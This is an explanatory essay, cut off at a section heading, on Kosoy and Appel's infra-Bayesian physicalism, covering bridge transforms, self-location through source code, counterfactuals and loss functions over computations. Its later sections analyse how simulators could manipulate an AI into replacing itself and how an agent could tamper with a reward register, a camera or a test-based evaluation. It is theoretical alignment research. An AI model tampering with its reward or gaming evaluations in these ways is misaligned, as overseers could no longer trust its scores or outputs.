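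The stone with a known output also raises a question about objectivity. If a program counts as running because the agent is certain of its output, the transform seems to describe the agent's knowledge rather than the universe. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is itself part of the physical world. Once it has learned that 7×9 is 63, the state of its memory, and therefore of the world, depends on that fact. Another agent that knows what the first one has learned should agree that the program runs. This account is reasonable for facts the agent has worked out, but less convincing for a hypothesis the agent merely considers, which can include a mathematical fact before anything in the world depends on it. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open and suggest looking for a theorem about when two physicalist agents must agree on which programs run.

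### Why the transform never rules a program out

The stone allows both α = {0, 1} and α = {0}. Every hypothesis allows a smaller α in the same way, because shrinking α can only make condition (2) delete more cases, so a contribution that passed before still passes. In the extreme case, α contains only the actual assignment of outputs, and the world runs every program in R. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that every contribution in Θ has a counterpart of this kind in Br(Θ). For the lamp, the probability that the program is running can be anything from 0.6 to 1. The transform can therefore establish that a program runs but can never rule it out.

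Kosoy and Appel accept this because an agent can always learn more about the details of its world. Suppose a hypothesis describes only the lamp's colour, and a second program makes no difference to it. A more detailed hypothesis adds a chip in the lamp's base that runs the second program and stores the result. If the transform had concluded from the colour alone that the second program was not running, the more detailed description would contradict it. Kosoy and Appel want further detail to narrow the possibilities without overturning anything. If t is the function that turns a detailed physical state into a coarse one, and t∗ applies it throughout a belief while leaving everything else alone, their Proposition 2.10 is

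t∗Br(Θ) ⊆ Br(t∗Θ)

A coarse description allows every possibility that the full description allows. Any coarse description might omit a chip, so it has to allow for every program.

Adding to a hypothesis physical detail that has no connection with programs does not change an agent's conclusions. If the more detailed hypothesis just adds scratches on the lamp, and their pattern depends only on the lamp's colour and chance, the transform gives the same result about programs as before.

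Because of this one-sidedness, the highest probability that the toy agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has seen a given series of measurement results is 1 for every series. The useful quantity is the highest probability that it has not seen them, which is close to 1 for results that standard quantum mechanics makes very unlikely and close to 0 for results that it makes very likely. The match is not exact, and the world can realize several incompatible series at once, as in the many-worlds interpretation. Still, the transform gives sensible answers in a setting much richer than a lamp, even though the starting hypothesis includes no rule for which result the agent experiences.

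*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a "conservative" bridge transform to remove the one-sidedness. It starts from the contributions whose sets α are as large as possible, so it can be used to conclude that the program has no connection with the stone. The drawback is that learning more can lead to a conclusion that was previously excluded. With one physical state and complete ignorance about outputs, the conservative transform rules out that the program is running, but if the agent then becomes certain of the output, the program is definitely running. With the original transform, a more precise hypothesis can only remove possibilities. The choice of transform also affects goals, because the original requires that an agent's loss never rise when more computations are realized, a condition called the monotonicity principle.

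### Combining hypotheses with different physics

An agent has many hypotheses, and each one has its own Φ. It can't average a belief about quantum fields with a belief about a grid of cells, because they are not beliefs about the same set of states. But every hypothesis uses the same Γ. Definition 1.2 therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical state and averages what is left. If ζ(i) is the prior probability of hypothesis Θᵢ, and pr means dropping the physical state, the combined belief is

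Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σ ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ)

For example, if the agent gives a probability of 0.75 to the lamp hypothesis and 0.25 to a hypothesis in which nothing depends on the program, the highest probability that the program is unrealized is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55.

The order in which an agent averages hypotheses and applies the bridge transform can matter when the hypotheses share the same states. Suppose that in one hypothesis a physical bit equals the program's output, and in another it equals the opposite. The program is certainly running in both. If the agent averages them with equal weights before applying the transform, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program returns, and the evidence that the program runs is lost. Applying the transform first preserves that evidence. Kosoy and Appel prove that the order makes no difference if each physical state also records which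 hypothesis it belongs to, so averaging first loses no evidence when the hypotheses have separate sets of states.

Description length enters through the weights ζ(i). Kosoy told Filan that these weights should come from a simplicity prior, but she and Appel have not defined one for physicalist hypotheses. She thinks it would be fairly easy to adapt Solomonoff's prior by letting its programs consult an outside source of answers, which would supply the Knightian uncertainty.

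Under a prior of this kind, longer hypotheses get less weight, and a hypothesis's length includes both its physics and the entanglement between physics and programs. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify this entanglement. Kosoy replied that the prior covers every possible entanglement, including none, and that the agent uses evidence to narrow them down. A hypothesis in which the lamp's colour depends on a program must include that dependence, which makes the hypothesis longer unless the dependence already follows from its physical laws. Unlike a bridge rule, the link between programs and physics does not have to translate the whole physical description into the pixels of one particular camera.

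## How the agent finds itself through its own source code

A physicalist agent looks for its own source code, a program G that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. If the universe runs G on some history, an agent with this code exists somewhere and has had exactly those experiences. The agent can therefore work out what a hypothesis predicts it will see by using the bridge transform to find the histories on which the universe runs G, without needing a rule that picks out its camera.

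### How a program can refer to itself

The agent needs the text of G to do this. A program cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers get around this with a quine, which *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines as a deterministic program that prints itself. A typical quine consists of some instructions and a stored text of those instructions. The instructions print the stored text twice, first as it stands and then in quotation marks. The first printing reproduces the instructions and the second reproduces the stored text, which together make up the whole program. An agent can use the same trick, known as quining, to write its full text into its memory and reason about it.

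The agent can know the text of G without knowing what G will return. It must keep Knightian uncertainty about its own outputs, because otherwise it could not meaningfully suppose that it acts differently.

The formalism treats G run on each history as a separate program in R. If a single output can't represent every possible action, several programs encode the action together. For example, with four possible actions and outputs of 0 or 1, each history needs two programs, one for each bit of the action. An element y of Γ therefore specifies a complete policy, meaning what the agent would do on every possible history, along with the outputs of all the other programs.

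### The red room

In the interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that is about to enter a room and will then lift its left or right hand. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent supposes first that its source code, G, returns "left" on seeing red, and then that it returns "right". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see red. If the world would be the same, the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to expect a red room.

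Suppose the only programs are G on red and G on green. Γ has four elements, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the hand the agent lifts on seeing red and the second is the hand it lifts on seeing green. In one hypothesis, a robot in a single red room lifts whichever hand G returns on red. If it lifts its left hand, the largest set α that the bridge transform allows is {LL, LR}. Both elements give the same answer on red, so the universe runs G on red. They differ on green, so nothing in this world depends on what the agent would do on seeing green. In another hypothesis, there is a red room and a green room, with a robot in each. If both robots lift their left hands, α can only be {LL}, and the universe runs G on both inputs.

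An agent that has seen a red room knows that the universe runs G on red. It chooses a complete policy in advance and keeps the hypotheses in which G doesn't run on red, but these have no effect on the part of the policy that deals with red rooms. Suppose the agent gives a prior probability of 0.75 to a world with only a green room and 0.25 to a world with only a red one. In the green world, its expected loss is 4 whatever its policy for red rooms. In the red world, its loss is 2 if it lifts its left hand and 6 if it lifts its right. The expected loss is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 for left and 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 for right. The whole difference comes from the red world, so left would still be better if that world had a prior probability of 0.01.

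This also lets the agent use its own existence as evidence, which a Cartesian agent cannot do. Suppose two theories of how the agent came to exist are equally long, but one gives a probability of 0.9 that the universe runs G and the other gives 0.001. If the agent's choice matters equally wherever G runs, the first theory has 900 times as much influence on the policy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also describes this effect in terms of the source code's influence under each hypothesis.

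A hypothesis in which the universe runs G on every possible history would make the agent's existence certain, but Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence too. Every action would be followed by every observation somewhere, so the choice of policy would hardly change the loss. They regard the exceptions, such as an agent that cares only about its actions and not its observations, as contrived.

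### Why the number of copies does not matter

The set α records whether the world determines what G returns on a given history, but not how many machines determine it. Filan asked about two universes, one with a single copy of the agent and one with ten, because some philosophers would say the agent is ten times as likely to be in the second. Kosoy replied that the number of copies is not even well defined for a physicalist agent.

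Kosoy's argument starts with two servers in different rooms, each running the same AI on the same input. It seems natural to call these two copies, and presumably they are still two if someone moves the servers into the same room. But suppose a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic-ray errors. It performs the same calculations as the two servers, yet most people would call it one computer. A computer with thicker wires also uses more matter for the same calculation, but it would be odd to say that it runs more copies of the agent. She sees no general way to tell where one copy ends and another begins.

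The argument shows that any exact count of copies would be partly arbitrary, but not quite that counting is meaningless. The boundary between a hill and a mountain is also arbitrary, yet people can still tell that the Alps contain more than one mountain. The case for ignoring copies is stronger when combined with the criterion for running a program, because a second server that always agrees with the first doesn't make the world depend on G in any new way.

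Extra machines can still affect whether G runs at all. If each of two servers has an independent 50% chance of being switched on, the probability that the universe runs G is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for one server. Once G is certain to run on a history, further servers running it on the same history change nothing.

Runs on different histories remain distinct. In the world with a red and a green room, Kosoy accepts that there are two copies in the sense of two branches, each with its own experiences. A physicalist agent knows that the universe runs G on both inputs, and it chooses its action for each by the loss that results from the whole policy. It assigns no probability to finding itself in a green room, whereas someone who counts copies could say that an agent with one counterpart in a red room and ten in green rooms should expect green with probability 10/11.

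### Which memories the agent answers for

The agent compares policies by supposing that it follows each one and working out the expected loss. One way to suppose that it follows a policy π, which Kosoy and Appel call the naive counterfactual, is to keep only the elements y in which G returns what π prescribes on every history. They reject this method because it makes the agent responsible for every run of its code, including any that someone starts with fabricated memories.

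An agent that has pulled a lever a thousand times and received food each time would like to conclude that the lever produces food. But according to one hypothesis, someone has started a copy of G with a made-up record of a thousand successful pulls and will punish the copy if it pulls again. The agent's policy is the same whether the record is real or made up, so the threatened punishment counts against pulling the real lever. More experience does not help, because for any record the agent could acquire, there is a hypothesis in which someone fabricates it. No theorem could then guarantee that the agent learns from experience, since learning requires trusting one's memory.

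Their remedy, in Definition 1.5, is to hold the agent responsible only on histories that really happened. For a given y and α, a history h is instantiated if

(1) for every earlier point g in h, where h records that the agent took action a, every element of α has G returning a on g; and

(2) h is the beginning of some complete record of actions and observations that is consistent with y.

The fair counterfactual for π keeps the pairs (y, α) in which G returns what π prescribes on every instantiated history. On all other histories G may return anything. The loss of a policy is then the worst expected loss that remains:

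L_pol(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α)

Here L is the agent's loss function, and θ ranges over those contributions in the agent's combined belief, Br(ζ ⋉ Θ), that put all their weight on the pairs the fair counterfactual keeps.

Condition (1) rules out the fabricated thousand pulls because the universe never ran G on the earlier parts of that record. It also rules out a record containing an action that G would not have taken, even if the universe ran G at every step. The condition requires logical continuity, not physical continuity. When Filan asked about sleep and general anaesthesia, Kosoy answered that a gap does not matter if the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. By the same reasoning, an agent switched off for a century and restarted with its record intact is still responsible for what it does next.

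Condition (2) concerns a computer that the agent can use for experiments. An action may tell the computer to run a program, and the next observation is then the result. If a history records that the computer returned 42 for 7×9, it is consistent only with those elements y in which 7×9 is 42. In every other y, the computer has malfunctioned and the agent is not responsible for what it does afterwards. Without this condition, the agent could not learn from its calculations, just as it could not learn from memories it had no reason to trust.

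Because of this exclusion, the agent treats the behavior of a copy with fabricated memories as an outside event that it cannot influence, even though the copy runs the same code as the original and will do whatever G does with those memories. Someone could start G with a false record designed to produce a harmful action, and the agent's planning would not account for it. The same is true of a real robot whose memory someone has edited. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that formal guarantees require assuming that memory is uncorrupted.

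Those guarantees do not exist yet. Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be achievable, such as a guarantee that if the agent can perform an experiment that reveals which universe it is in and adds almost nothing to its loss, its total loss will be about the same as if it had known from the start. Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative, and their one result in its favour is that the fair counterfactual never depends on what a policy prescribes for histories that the policy makes impossible. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does not help decide between the naive and fair counterfactuals, because the theorems about its quantum model hold for both.

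### The towel over the camera

A Cartesian agent must take seriously the possibility that putting a towel over its camera changes the laws of physics. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the problem of privilege and says that solving it was the main motivation for the theory.

A physicalist hypothesis doesn't define the pixels, so an exception has no definition to reuse. The exception could refer to the agent's experience through G instead of defining the camera in terms of fields. It would state that the universe departs from ordinary physics so as to run G on black input from then on. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about as many bits as it takes to describe G. If G takes 10,000 bits, the exception starts out 2^10,000 times less probable than ordinary physics, so the agent can safely ignore it. For a Cartesian agent whose exception takes 20 bits, the factor is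 2^20.

The agent's knowledge of G does not shorten the exception's description, because the prior measures description length in a general programming language that has no short name for G. The protection depends on G being long, so a learning program with very compact source code would have less of it, though even 1,000 bits would make the exception negligible for most purposes. Exceptions that are simple in physical terms, such as a constant that changes above a certain temperature, still have short descriptions. That seems right, since physicists also take such possibilities seriously.

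### Simulators who offer a simpler bridge rule

Kosoy and Appel's most unusual argument against Cartesian agents concerns hypothetical beings who manipulate an agent by simulating it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised the argument, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents it at length. A hypothesis about these simulators is a program, so a simplicity prior gives it some weight even if they don't exist.

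Suppose a universe with fairly simple laws contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours. They reason that people in a universe like ours would build a powerful AI with a Cartesian prior, and they simulate what that AI would observe. They then write these observations somewhere easy to describe in terms of their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. The AI now has two explanations of its observations. One consists of our physics and a long bridge rule that locates the pixels of a camera, and the other of the simulators' physics and a short bridge rule that locates the spins. If the simulators, their computers and their simulation follow from the laws of that universe, they add nothing to the length of the second explanation.

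In Kosoy's illustration, the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much weight. The AI's observations cannot reduce this lead while the simulation matches reality. The AI becomes practically certain that it is in the simulation, and the simulators can then choose when the simulation diverges from reality. They might make something wonderful happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a program they chose, and something terrible happen if it does not. This prediction is false in our world, but the AI finds this out only after it has replaced itself. Filan added that if the AI expects a catastrophe whenever it deviates from a certain policy, it never deviates and so never learns that the threat was empty.

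The simulators can write only a limited number of observation streams in places that are easy to describe, because there are at most 2^k addresses of k bits. They would have to choose their targets, and an AI about to become very powerful is an obvious choice. Kosoy thinks this makes the hypothesis more convincing to the AI. In the ordinary explanation, the bridge rule has to specify, as a brute fact, that the observations come from this AI's camera and not from a clump of dust, whereas the simulation hypothesis explains that they come from this AI because it was worth attacking.

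One objection is that a good prior should produce reasonable beliefs, so if an AI with such a prior concludes that it is probably in a simulation, people should believe this too, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this as its author's earlier view, which the author has since partly given up. Kosoy replies that the AI and its users can see the same evidence and still disagree, because each Cartesian agent has a prior written from its own point of view. The simulators have shortened the bridge rule for the AI but not for the users. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, but his theorem does not apply when the priors differ. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that a similar theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe, which would prevent the AI from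 reaching a conclusion that its users should reject.

Removing bridge rules weakens the attack because the true hypothesis no longer needs 100 extra bits to find a camera. The true hypothesis and the simulation hypothesis both describe a universe that runs G on the AI's history, and neither includes a rule for where to read the observations. Kosoy and Appel conclude that simulation hypotheses would still have some weight but would not be overwhelmingly more likely than the truth. This would also help a cautious agent that acts only when all sufficiently probable hypotheses agree, because it could use a higher probability threshold.

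The simulators still have some advantages. If their laws of physics are 30 bits shorter than ours, their hypothesis can start out about a billion times more probable. The length of G's description, which protects the agent in the towel example, does not protect it here. The towel hypothesis has to contain G, but a hypothesis about simulators need only contain the laws that produce them, because they could work out G for themselves and choose to run it. They could even run G on black input forever. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that Christiano's argument depends little on the details of Solomonoff's prior and can be replaced by a more general one. If that is correct, changing the prior may leave much of the danger in place.

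### When there is a real boundary

Some agents interact with their surroundings only through fixed inputs and outputs, and a general theory should give the usual answers for them. Kosoy and Appel check this by translating a Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis. In the simplest version, the only programs are G run on each possible history, so Γ is the set of policies. The physical states are the complete records of actions and observations. The hypothesis combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with the environment's rule for which records each policy produces.

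For example, suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent sees red or green, and the agent then lifts one hand. If the complete record is "red, left", the largest α contains the two policies that lift the left hand on red. These policies differ on green, so the universe runs G on red alone. In general, under the bridge transform, the histories on which G certainly runs are exactly those that occur. For an agent that cares only about its own history, the physicalist loss of every policy then equals its Cartesian loss (Corollary 4.3), so physicalist and Cartesian agents of this kind rank all policies the same way.

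Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent that can use a computer to run programs other than G, provided those programs are not entangled with the agent's policy. The bridge transform no longer determines exactly which of these other programs the universe runs, but this does not matter to an agent whose loss depends only on its own history.

Both results assume that the computer reports correctly and that the agent's observations depend only on what it has done, not on what it would have done in other situations. These conditions imply that nobody runs G on a history that did not occur. A machine that predicts the agent by simulating it violates these conditions. Suppose the machine shows a simulated agent an empty box, observes its reaction, and then decides whether to put money in the real box. A Cartesian agent that finds the money counts only the full box as its experience. For a physicalist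 agent, the universe has also run G on the sight of an empty box, so that experience is just as real and can contribute to its loss. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that agents with less selfish goals should be able to avoid, but they have not shown how. The same difference arises if the agent simulates itself on its own computer, because a physicalist agent should then expect to have the experiences it simulates.

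## How goals are written as preferences over computations

A physicalist agent's loss function, L(y, α), specifies its goals, where y gives the outputs of all programs and α contains what the physical world determines about them. A selfish agent's loss depends on its own history. Most goals that people would give a machine concern other things, such as paperclips, diamonds or the well-being of someone the machine never sees. Kosoy and Appel have to express these goals through L too, even though the physical state is not one of its arguments.

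### A second bridge rule

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the loss depends only on actions and observations. Kosoy told Filan that this is a fault, because an agent should be able to care about a person's suffering without seeing the person. Defining the loss on physical states would avoid this fault but create another problem, known as an ontological crisis, because each hypothesis has its own set of states, Φ. An agent that wants paperclips may predict the world best by using quantum fields, but a loss defined on arrangements of paperclips does not assign a value to a configuration of quantum fields.

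One repair is to choose a fixed set of states, Φ₀, for writing down the goal and to require every hypothesis to include a map

ν: Φ → Φ₀

For a paperclip maximizer, the function ν would take a configuration x of quantum fields and return the number, position and colour of the paperclips in it. The loss would then depend on ν(x) instead of x. Kosoy and Appel reject this approach because ν is a second bridge rule. It translates physics into the things the agent values, just as the first translates physics into the agent's observations, and it has the same faults.

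For example, the towel problem returns because a hypothesis that contains ν can refer to paperclips in a few bits, so an exception about paperclips adds little to its length. In Kosoy and Appel's example, the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. An agent might then refuse to paint its last grey paperclip red, to avoid changing the laws of nature. The simulators also return, because they could write a record of our world's paperclips into the smallest parts of their own universe, where a very short ν could read it.

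Kosoy and Appel do not mention a further difficulty: experience cannot correct ν. If two hypotheses have the same physics and the same rule for observations, but one of them counts staples as paperclips, they will always predict the same observations. The one with the shorter map therefore keeps more weight, whatever is observed. Experience can correct a wrong bridge rule for observations, because such a rule makes wrong predictions.

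### A loss on programs

Kosoy and Appel treat value as a property of the computations that physical processes realize. Their loss function L is defined on pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. Every hypothesis uses the same Γ, so L gives a definite number whatever physics the hypothesis describes.

L can be lower if the universe runs a program that calculates how a particular person's brain responds to a warm bath. Kosoy gave Filan a selfish version, in which the agent wants the universe to run the agent's own source code on an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. A more social agent could care about programs that represent other people, or about one large program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it.

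*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that this also makes it easier to say when two agents have the same goal. The losses of two Cartesian agents with different sensors and limbs are functions on different sets of histories, so they cannot be compared directly, whereas the losses of all physicalist agents are functions on the same set of pairs. Selfish goals still need care, because "my own happiness" refers to the agent's source code. If Alice is selfish and an AI copies her loss function exactly, the AI's goal is for Alice's program to have pleasant experiences. If it copies only the formula and substitutes its own source code, its goal is to have them itself.

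The agent drops the physical state before it calculates the loss, so it cannot have preferences about physics itself. Physics still matters because it determines which programs run. Filan asked about someone who wants chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy replied that a physicalist agent cannot want this, since it cares about which computations run and not what they run on. She added that one could object to this, or find it liberating because learning what the universe is made of need not change how much one likes trees and happy people.

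### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with a Cartesian loss, L(d), which gives a number to each complete record d of actions and observations. Definition 3.1 in Kosoy and Appel's theory converts this into a function of y and α. An experienced history, ha, consists of an instantiated history h and the action a that G returns on h according to every element of α. If X is the set of experienced histories, then

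L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X of ( max over d beginning with ha of L(d) )

For each experienced history, the formula finds the worst complete record that begins with it. The loss is the lowest of these worst cases.

Suppose an agent's complete record covers two rooms, its loss depends only on the rooms' colours, and the universe runs G on three separate histories.

| Experienced history | Losses of the complete records that begin with it | Worst |
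|---|---|---|
| Red room, then white room | 6 | 6 |
| Green room, then white room | 3 | 3 |
| Blue room, then nothing | 1, 4 or 9 | 9 |

The agent's loss is 3. The first room of each longer history is also an experienced history by itself, but including it doesn't change the loss. The shorter history has more possible continuations, so its worst continuation is at least as bad as the longer history's worst one.

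The best-off copy therefore determines the loss. If the second room on the red history improved so that its loss fell from 6 to 4, the agent would gain nothing. Without the green history, the agent's loss would be 6. The blue history ends early, and the formula gives it the loss of its worst possible continuation, which is 9, even if by far the most likely continuation had a loss of 1. So for a selfish agent with a single copy, death is as bad as the worst life that could have followed.

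A selfish physicalist agent treats copies differently from chance outcomes. If a fair coin determines whether the universe runs the red history or the green one, each outcome has its own α, and the agent's expected loss is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. If the universe certainly runs both, the agent's loss is 3, so it prefers having a good and a bad copy to a coin toss between the two lives.

This matters in quantum mechanics, where the universe may realize several incompatible series of measurement results. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the selfish loss to an agent that makes quantum measurements and finds that the agent's loss can differ from the standard calculation after even a single measurement. The physicalist agent typically gives more weight to branches with lower losses. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, both calculations give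 the same lowest average loss per step in the long run. If the first measurement fixes the agent's whole future, the losses can remain different, but the same policies are still optimal in the long run under both calculations.

Kosoy and Appel call Definition 3.1 somewhat arbitrary. The conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* allows many other losses for a selfish agent with several copies, including ones that give weight to the copies that are worse off.

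### States that the agent does not observe

To write a goal about unobserved states, a designer has to supply three things:

- a transition program T, which takes a state, the agent's action and a choice by nature, and returns the next state;
- an observation rule E, which gives the observation that each state produces;
- a loss L on complete records that include the states as well as the actions and observations.

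Nature's choice covers whatever the other inputs leave open. A history that includes states is admissible if the agent has experienced its actions and observations, each observation is the one E gives, and each new state is the one T returns according to every element of α. Definition 3.2 uses the same formula as before, with admissible histories in place of experienced ones.

The magic box from Cohen's argument fits this scheme if the state contains the number on the box and the number in front of the camera, E returns the number in front of the camera, and the loss is 1 minus the number on the box. If the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds up a sheet marked 0.9, the agent observes 0.9 but its loss is 0.4. A history in which the box displays 0.9 would fit the same observations, but it would count beyond its first step only if the universe also ran T on that history's states.

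Kosoy's earlier *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studied such goals for Cartesian agents. The agent does not see its reward but can estimate it at any time with an experiment, which may reduce the reward. In one example, a paperclip maximizer pulls levers on the outside of a closed box to shape the scrap metal inside into paperclips. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To produce and keep paperclips, it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

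If rewards were attached to hidden states, two states could have different rewards even though no experiment could tell them apart, and such an agent could never learn which action is better. The essay therefore defines reward as a function of an "instrumental state", which specifies the probability of every observation after every course of action. The function must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of two states must be the corresponding weighted average of their rewards, so an even mixture of states with rewards 0 and 1 has reward 0.5. By Theorem 1, there is an experiment for any such function whose average score equals the reward of the experiment's starting state.

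An agent with an instrumental reward function can want a high number on the magic box even while a sheet covers the camera, because it could remove the sheet and look. But if it glues the sheet on so firmly that no action could ever reveal the box or anything that depends on it, a box that displays 0.6 and one that displays 0.9 belong to the same instrumental state and must bring the same reward. The physicalist loss can still differ between the two cases, because T and L refer to the number on the box whether or not anyone can observe it. The earlier essay proves a bound on how much reward an instrumental agent loses while it learns, but physicalist agents do not yet have a comparable guarantee.

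Both theories have trouble with the agent's own destruction. In the earlier essay's example, a bodyguard robot can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same special observation forever after its destruction, being destroyed is a single instrumental state, with the same reward whether the person lives or dies. Definition 3.2 also has a problem here, because it requires the agent to have experienced every admissible history. Once the robot stops running, the formula takes the worst case for everything that follows, including what happens to the person. Kosoy and Appel briefly describe another version, in which T does not take the agent's action as an input. The agent then affects the outcome only because its policy changes the inputs on which the universe runs T. This kind of loss need not refer to the agent, so the robot could value the person's survival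 after its own destruction.

### Gliders and diamonds

Kosoy and Appel work out a loss for Conway's Game of Life that doesn't refer to any agent. The game is a mathematical world, a grid of square cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that travels diagonally. Suppose an agent in our universe wants gliders to exist. The programs it values are the rules of the Game of Life. For each number of steps t, a program Tₜ takes the states of a patch of cells and returns the state of the central cell t steps later. One step requires a patch of 3 × 3 = 9 cells, and two steps require 5 × 5 = 25.

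In Definition 3.3, an admissible history is a finite piece of the grid's past and present. It must include every earlier cell on which its cells depend, and the programs Tₜ must produce the later cells from the earlier ones according to every element of α. The loss is again that of the best admissible history, assuming the worst possible contents everywhere outside it. The first time step has no earlier cells to check, so the loss has to count gliders at later steps. Otherwise the agent would get gliders without the universe computing anything.

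Under this definition, an agent that wants many gliders may be satisfied by computing one, because the programs take the contents of a patch as input but not its position. If the universe computes the path of one glider across an empty region, it has also computed everything needed for a history with ten such gliders, far apart on an otherwise empty grid, so that history is admissible. Histories in which gliders collide or travel close together require computing additional patches. Kosoy and Appel do not discuss this consequence, but it is similar to their view that the number of copies of an agent does not matter. A designer who cares about quantity would need a different definition, perhaps one in which the programs also take a position as input.

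To value diamonds, the agent also needs a theory of physics that defines them. One could use classical physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or use simple quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions might pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in another. Kosoy and Appel say neither is the right choice, since it is a matter of definition. The chosen theory then has the same role as the rules of the Game of Life. The agent values the program that calculates how the theory's world develops, and a history with diamonds counts if the universe runs this program on that history. Knightian uncertainty covers whatever the theory leaves open. Kosoy and Appel think human values have much the same form, but are based on a "theory of people" that is implicit in the brain.

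They leave theories that involve chance as an open problem. A history is admissible only if the program returns one definite next state, but a theory of radioactive decay gives only the probability that an atom will decay in the next second. Letting nature choose whether the atom decays would fit the scheme for unobserved states, but the formula takes the best admissible history. If the universe ran the program for both choices, a decay with a probability of 0.001 would therefore count as much as one with a probability of 0.999.

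It is also unclear whether an ordinary diamond runs the program. If the loss uses classical chemistry but the world consists of quantum fields, the chemistry describes a real diamond only approximately. The diamond's behavior may then settle only the first few digits of the program's output. The program would be only partly realized, and Definition 3.2 or 3.3 would not count the history. A coarser theory might avoid this by returning only the facts that matter, such as whether a lump of carbon is still a diamond a second later. Kosoy and Appel give no example in which a realistic physical hypothesis realizes a program from a different theory. The bridge transform replaces the map ν in principle, but without such an example, how well it works is unknown.

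### What "reward register" could mean

Kosoy and Appel do not discuss reward signals in these constructions. To compare goals about a signal with goals about the world, we have to extend their definitions to a reward register, the place in a machine that holds its current reward. "Reward register" could refer to the number that the agent's program receives, the memory cell that stores it, or the output of the program that calculates it.

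A goal about the number that G receives is the easiest to express. A physicalist agent can treat the reward as part of each observation, so every history on which the universe runs G contains the rewards so far. A designer can then set L(d) to minus the sum of the rewards in d and use Definition 3.1. If one complete record contains the rewards 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 and another contains 0.9 three times, their losses are −2.1 and −2.7. If the universe runs G on both, the agent's loss is −2.7.

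This goal is satisfied if the universe runs G, on any machine, on a history with high rewards. The goal does not refer to a wire or camera. A fabricated record of high rewards does not satisfy it, because the record is not an experienced history.

A memory cell is part of the physical state, which the agent drops before it calculates the loss. To give the agent a goal about the cell, a designer has to represent the cell in some program's output. For example, the transition program T could describe how the machine's memory changes from one step to the next, with the cell as one component of the state. The designer could also define a memory chip in terms of a theory of physics, as one would define a diamond. Either way, the agent values runs of a program in which the cell holds a high number, and the particular piece of silicon has no special status. The magic box is also a physical object,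 so it too has to be represented in a program's output. Cohen's proximal and distal models both refer to physical things, so each needs a program to represent it before it can become a physicalist goal. This requirement doesn't determine how many bits each program takes.

The third meaning concerns an evaluation program, V, which scores an input. In Cohen's example, V could be the character-recognition program, which takes a camera image and returns the number in it. V's output for a given image is a mathematical fact. If V returns 0.6 for an image of the box, an agent that overwrites the result with 0.9 has changed the contents of a memory cell but not what V returns for that image. *Value learners and wireheading* makes a similar point about agents that learn their utility function from experience. The updates to the function are an abstract process, so the agent cannot take control of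 them as it could a physical reward channel.

The agent can still influence which inputs the universe runs V on. If the agent puts a sheet marked 0.9 in front of the camera, the machine runs V on an image of that sheet, and V correctly returns 0.9. The next table compares this with two other kinds of interference. In one, the agent overwrites the memory cell with 0.9 before G reads it. In the other, it leaves the cell alone and alters the signal between the cell and G. The box displays 0.6 in all three cases.

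| Goal refers to | Sheet over the camera | Overwritten cell | Altered signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that G receives | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Number in the memory cell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Output of V on the camera image | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Number on the box | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A goal about V's output therefore protects against interference after V has run, but not against interference with the camera. The table covers only this one machine, but unless the loss also specifies where V's input comes from, a run of V on a favourable image anywhere in the universe could satisfy the goal.

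The agent can also influence V's output directly if V depends on G. Suppose V simulates the agent in a hundred test cases and returns the fraction in which it acts well. This score is still a mathematical fact, but it is a fact about the agent's own program, so the agent can improve it by choosing a policy that acts well in the tests.

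## Whether signal-based or world-based goals gain prior weight

Under a simplicity prior, a Cartesian agent favours whichever of Cohen's two models has the shorter rule for reading off the reward. A physicalist agent has no such rule, so the comparison must be redone separately for the agent's beliefs about its reward and for its goals. Kosoy and Appel make neither comparison, so this section derives both from their published definitions, using invented bit counts.

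### What ordinary physics implies about reward

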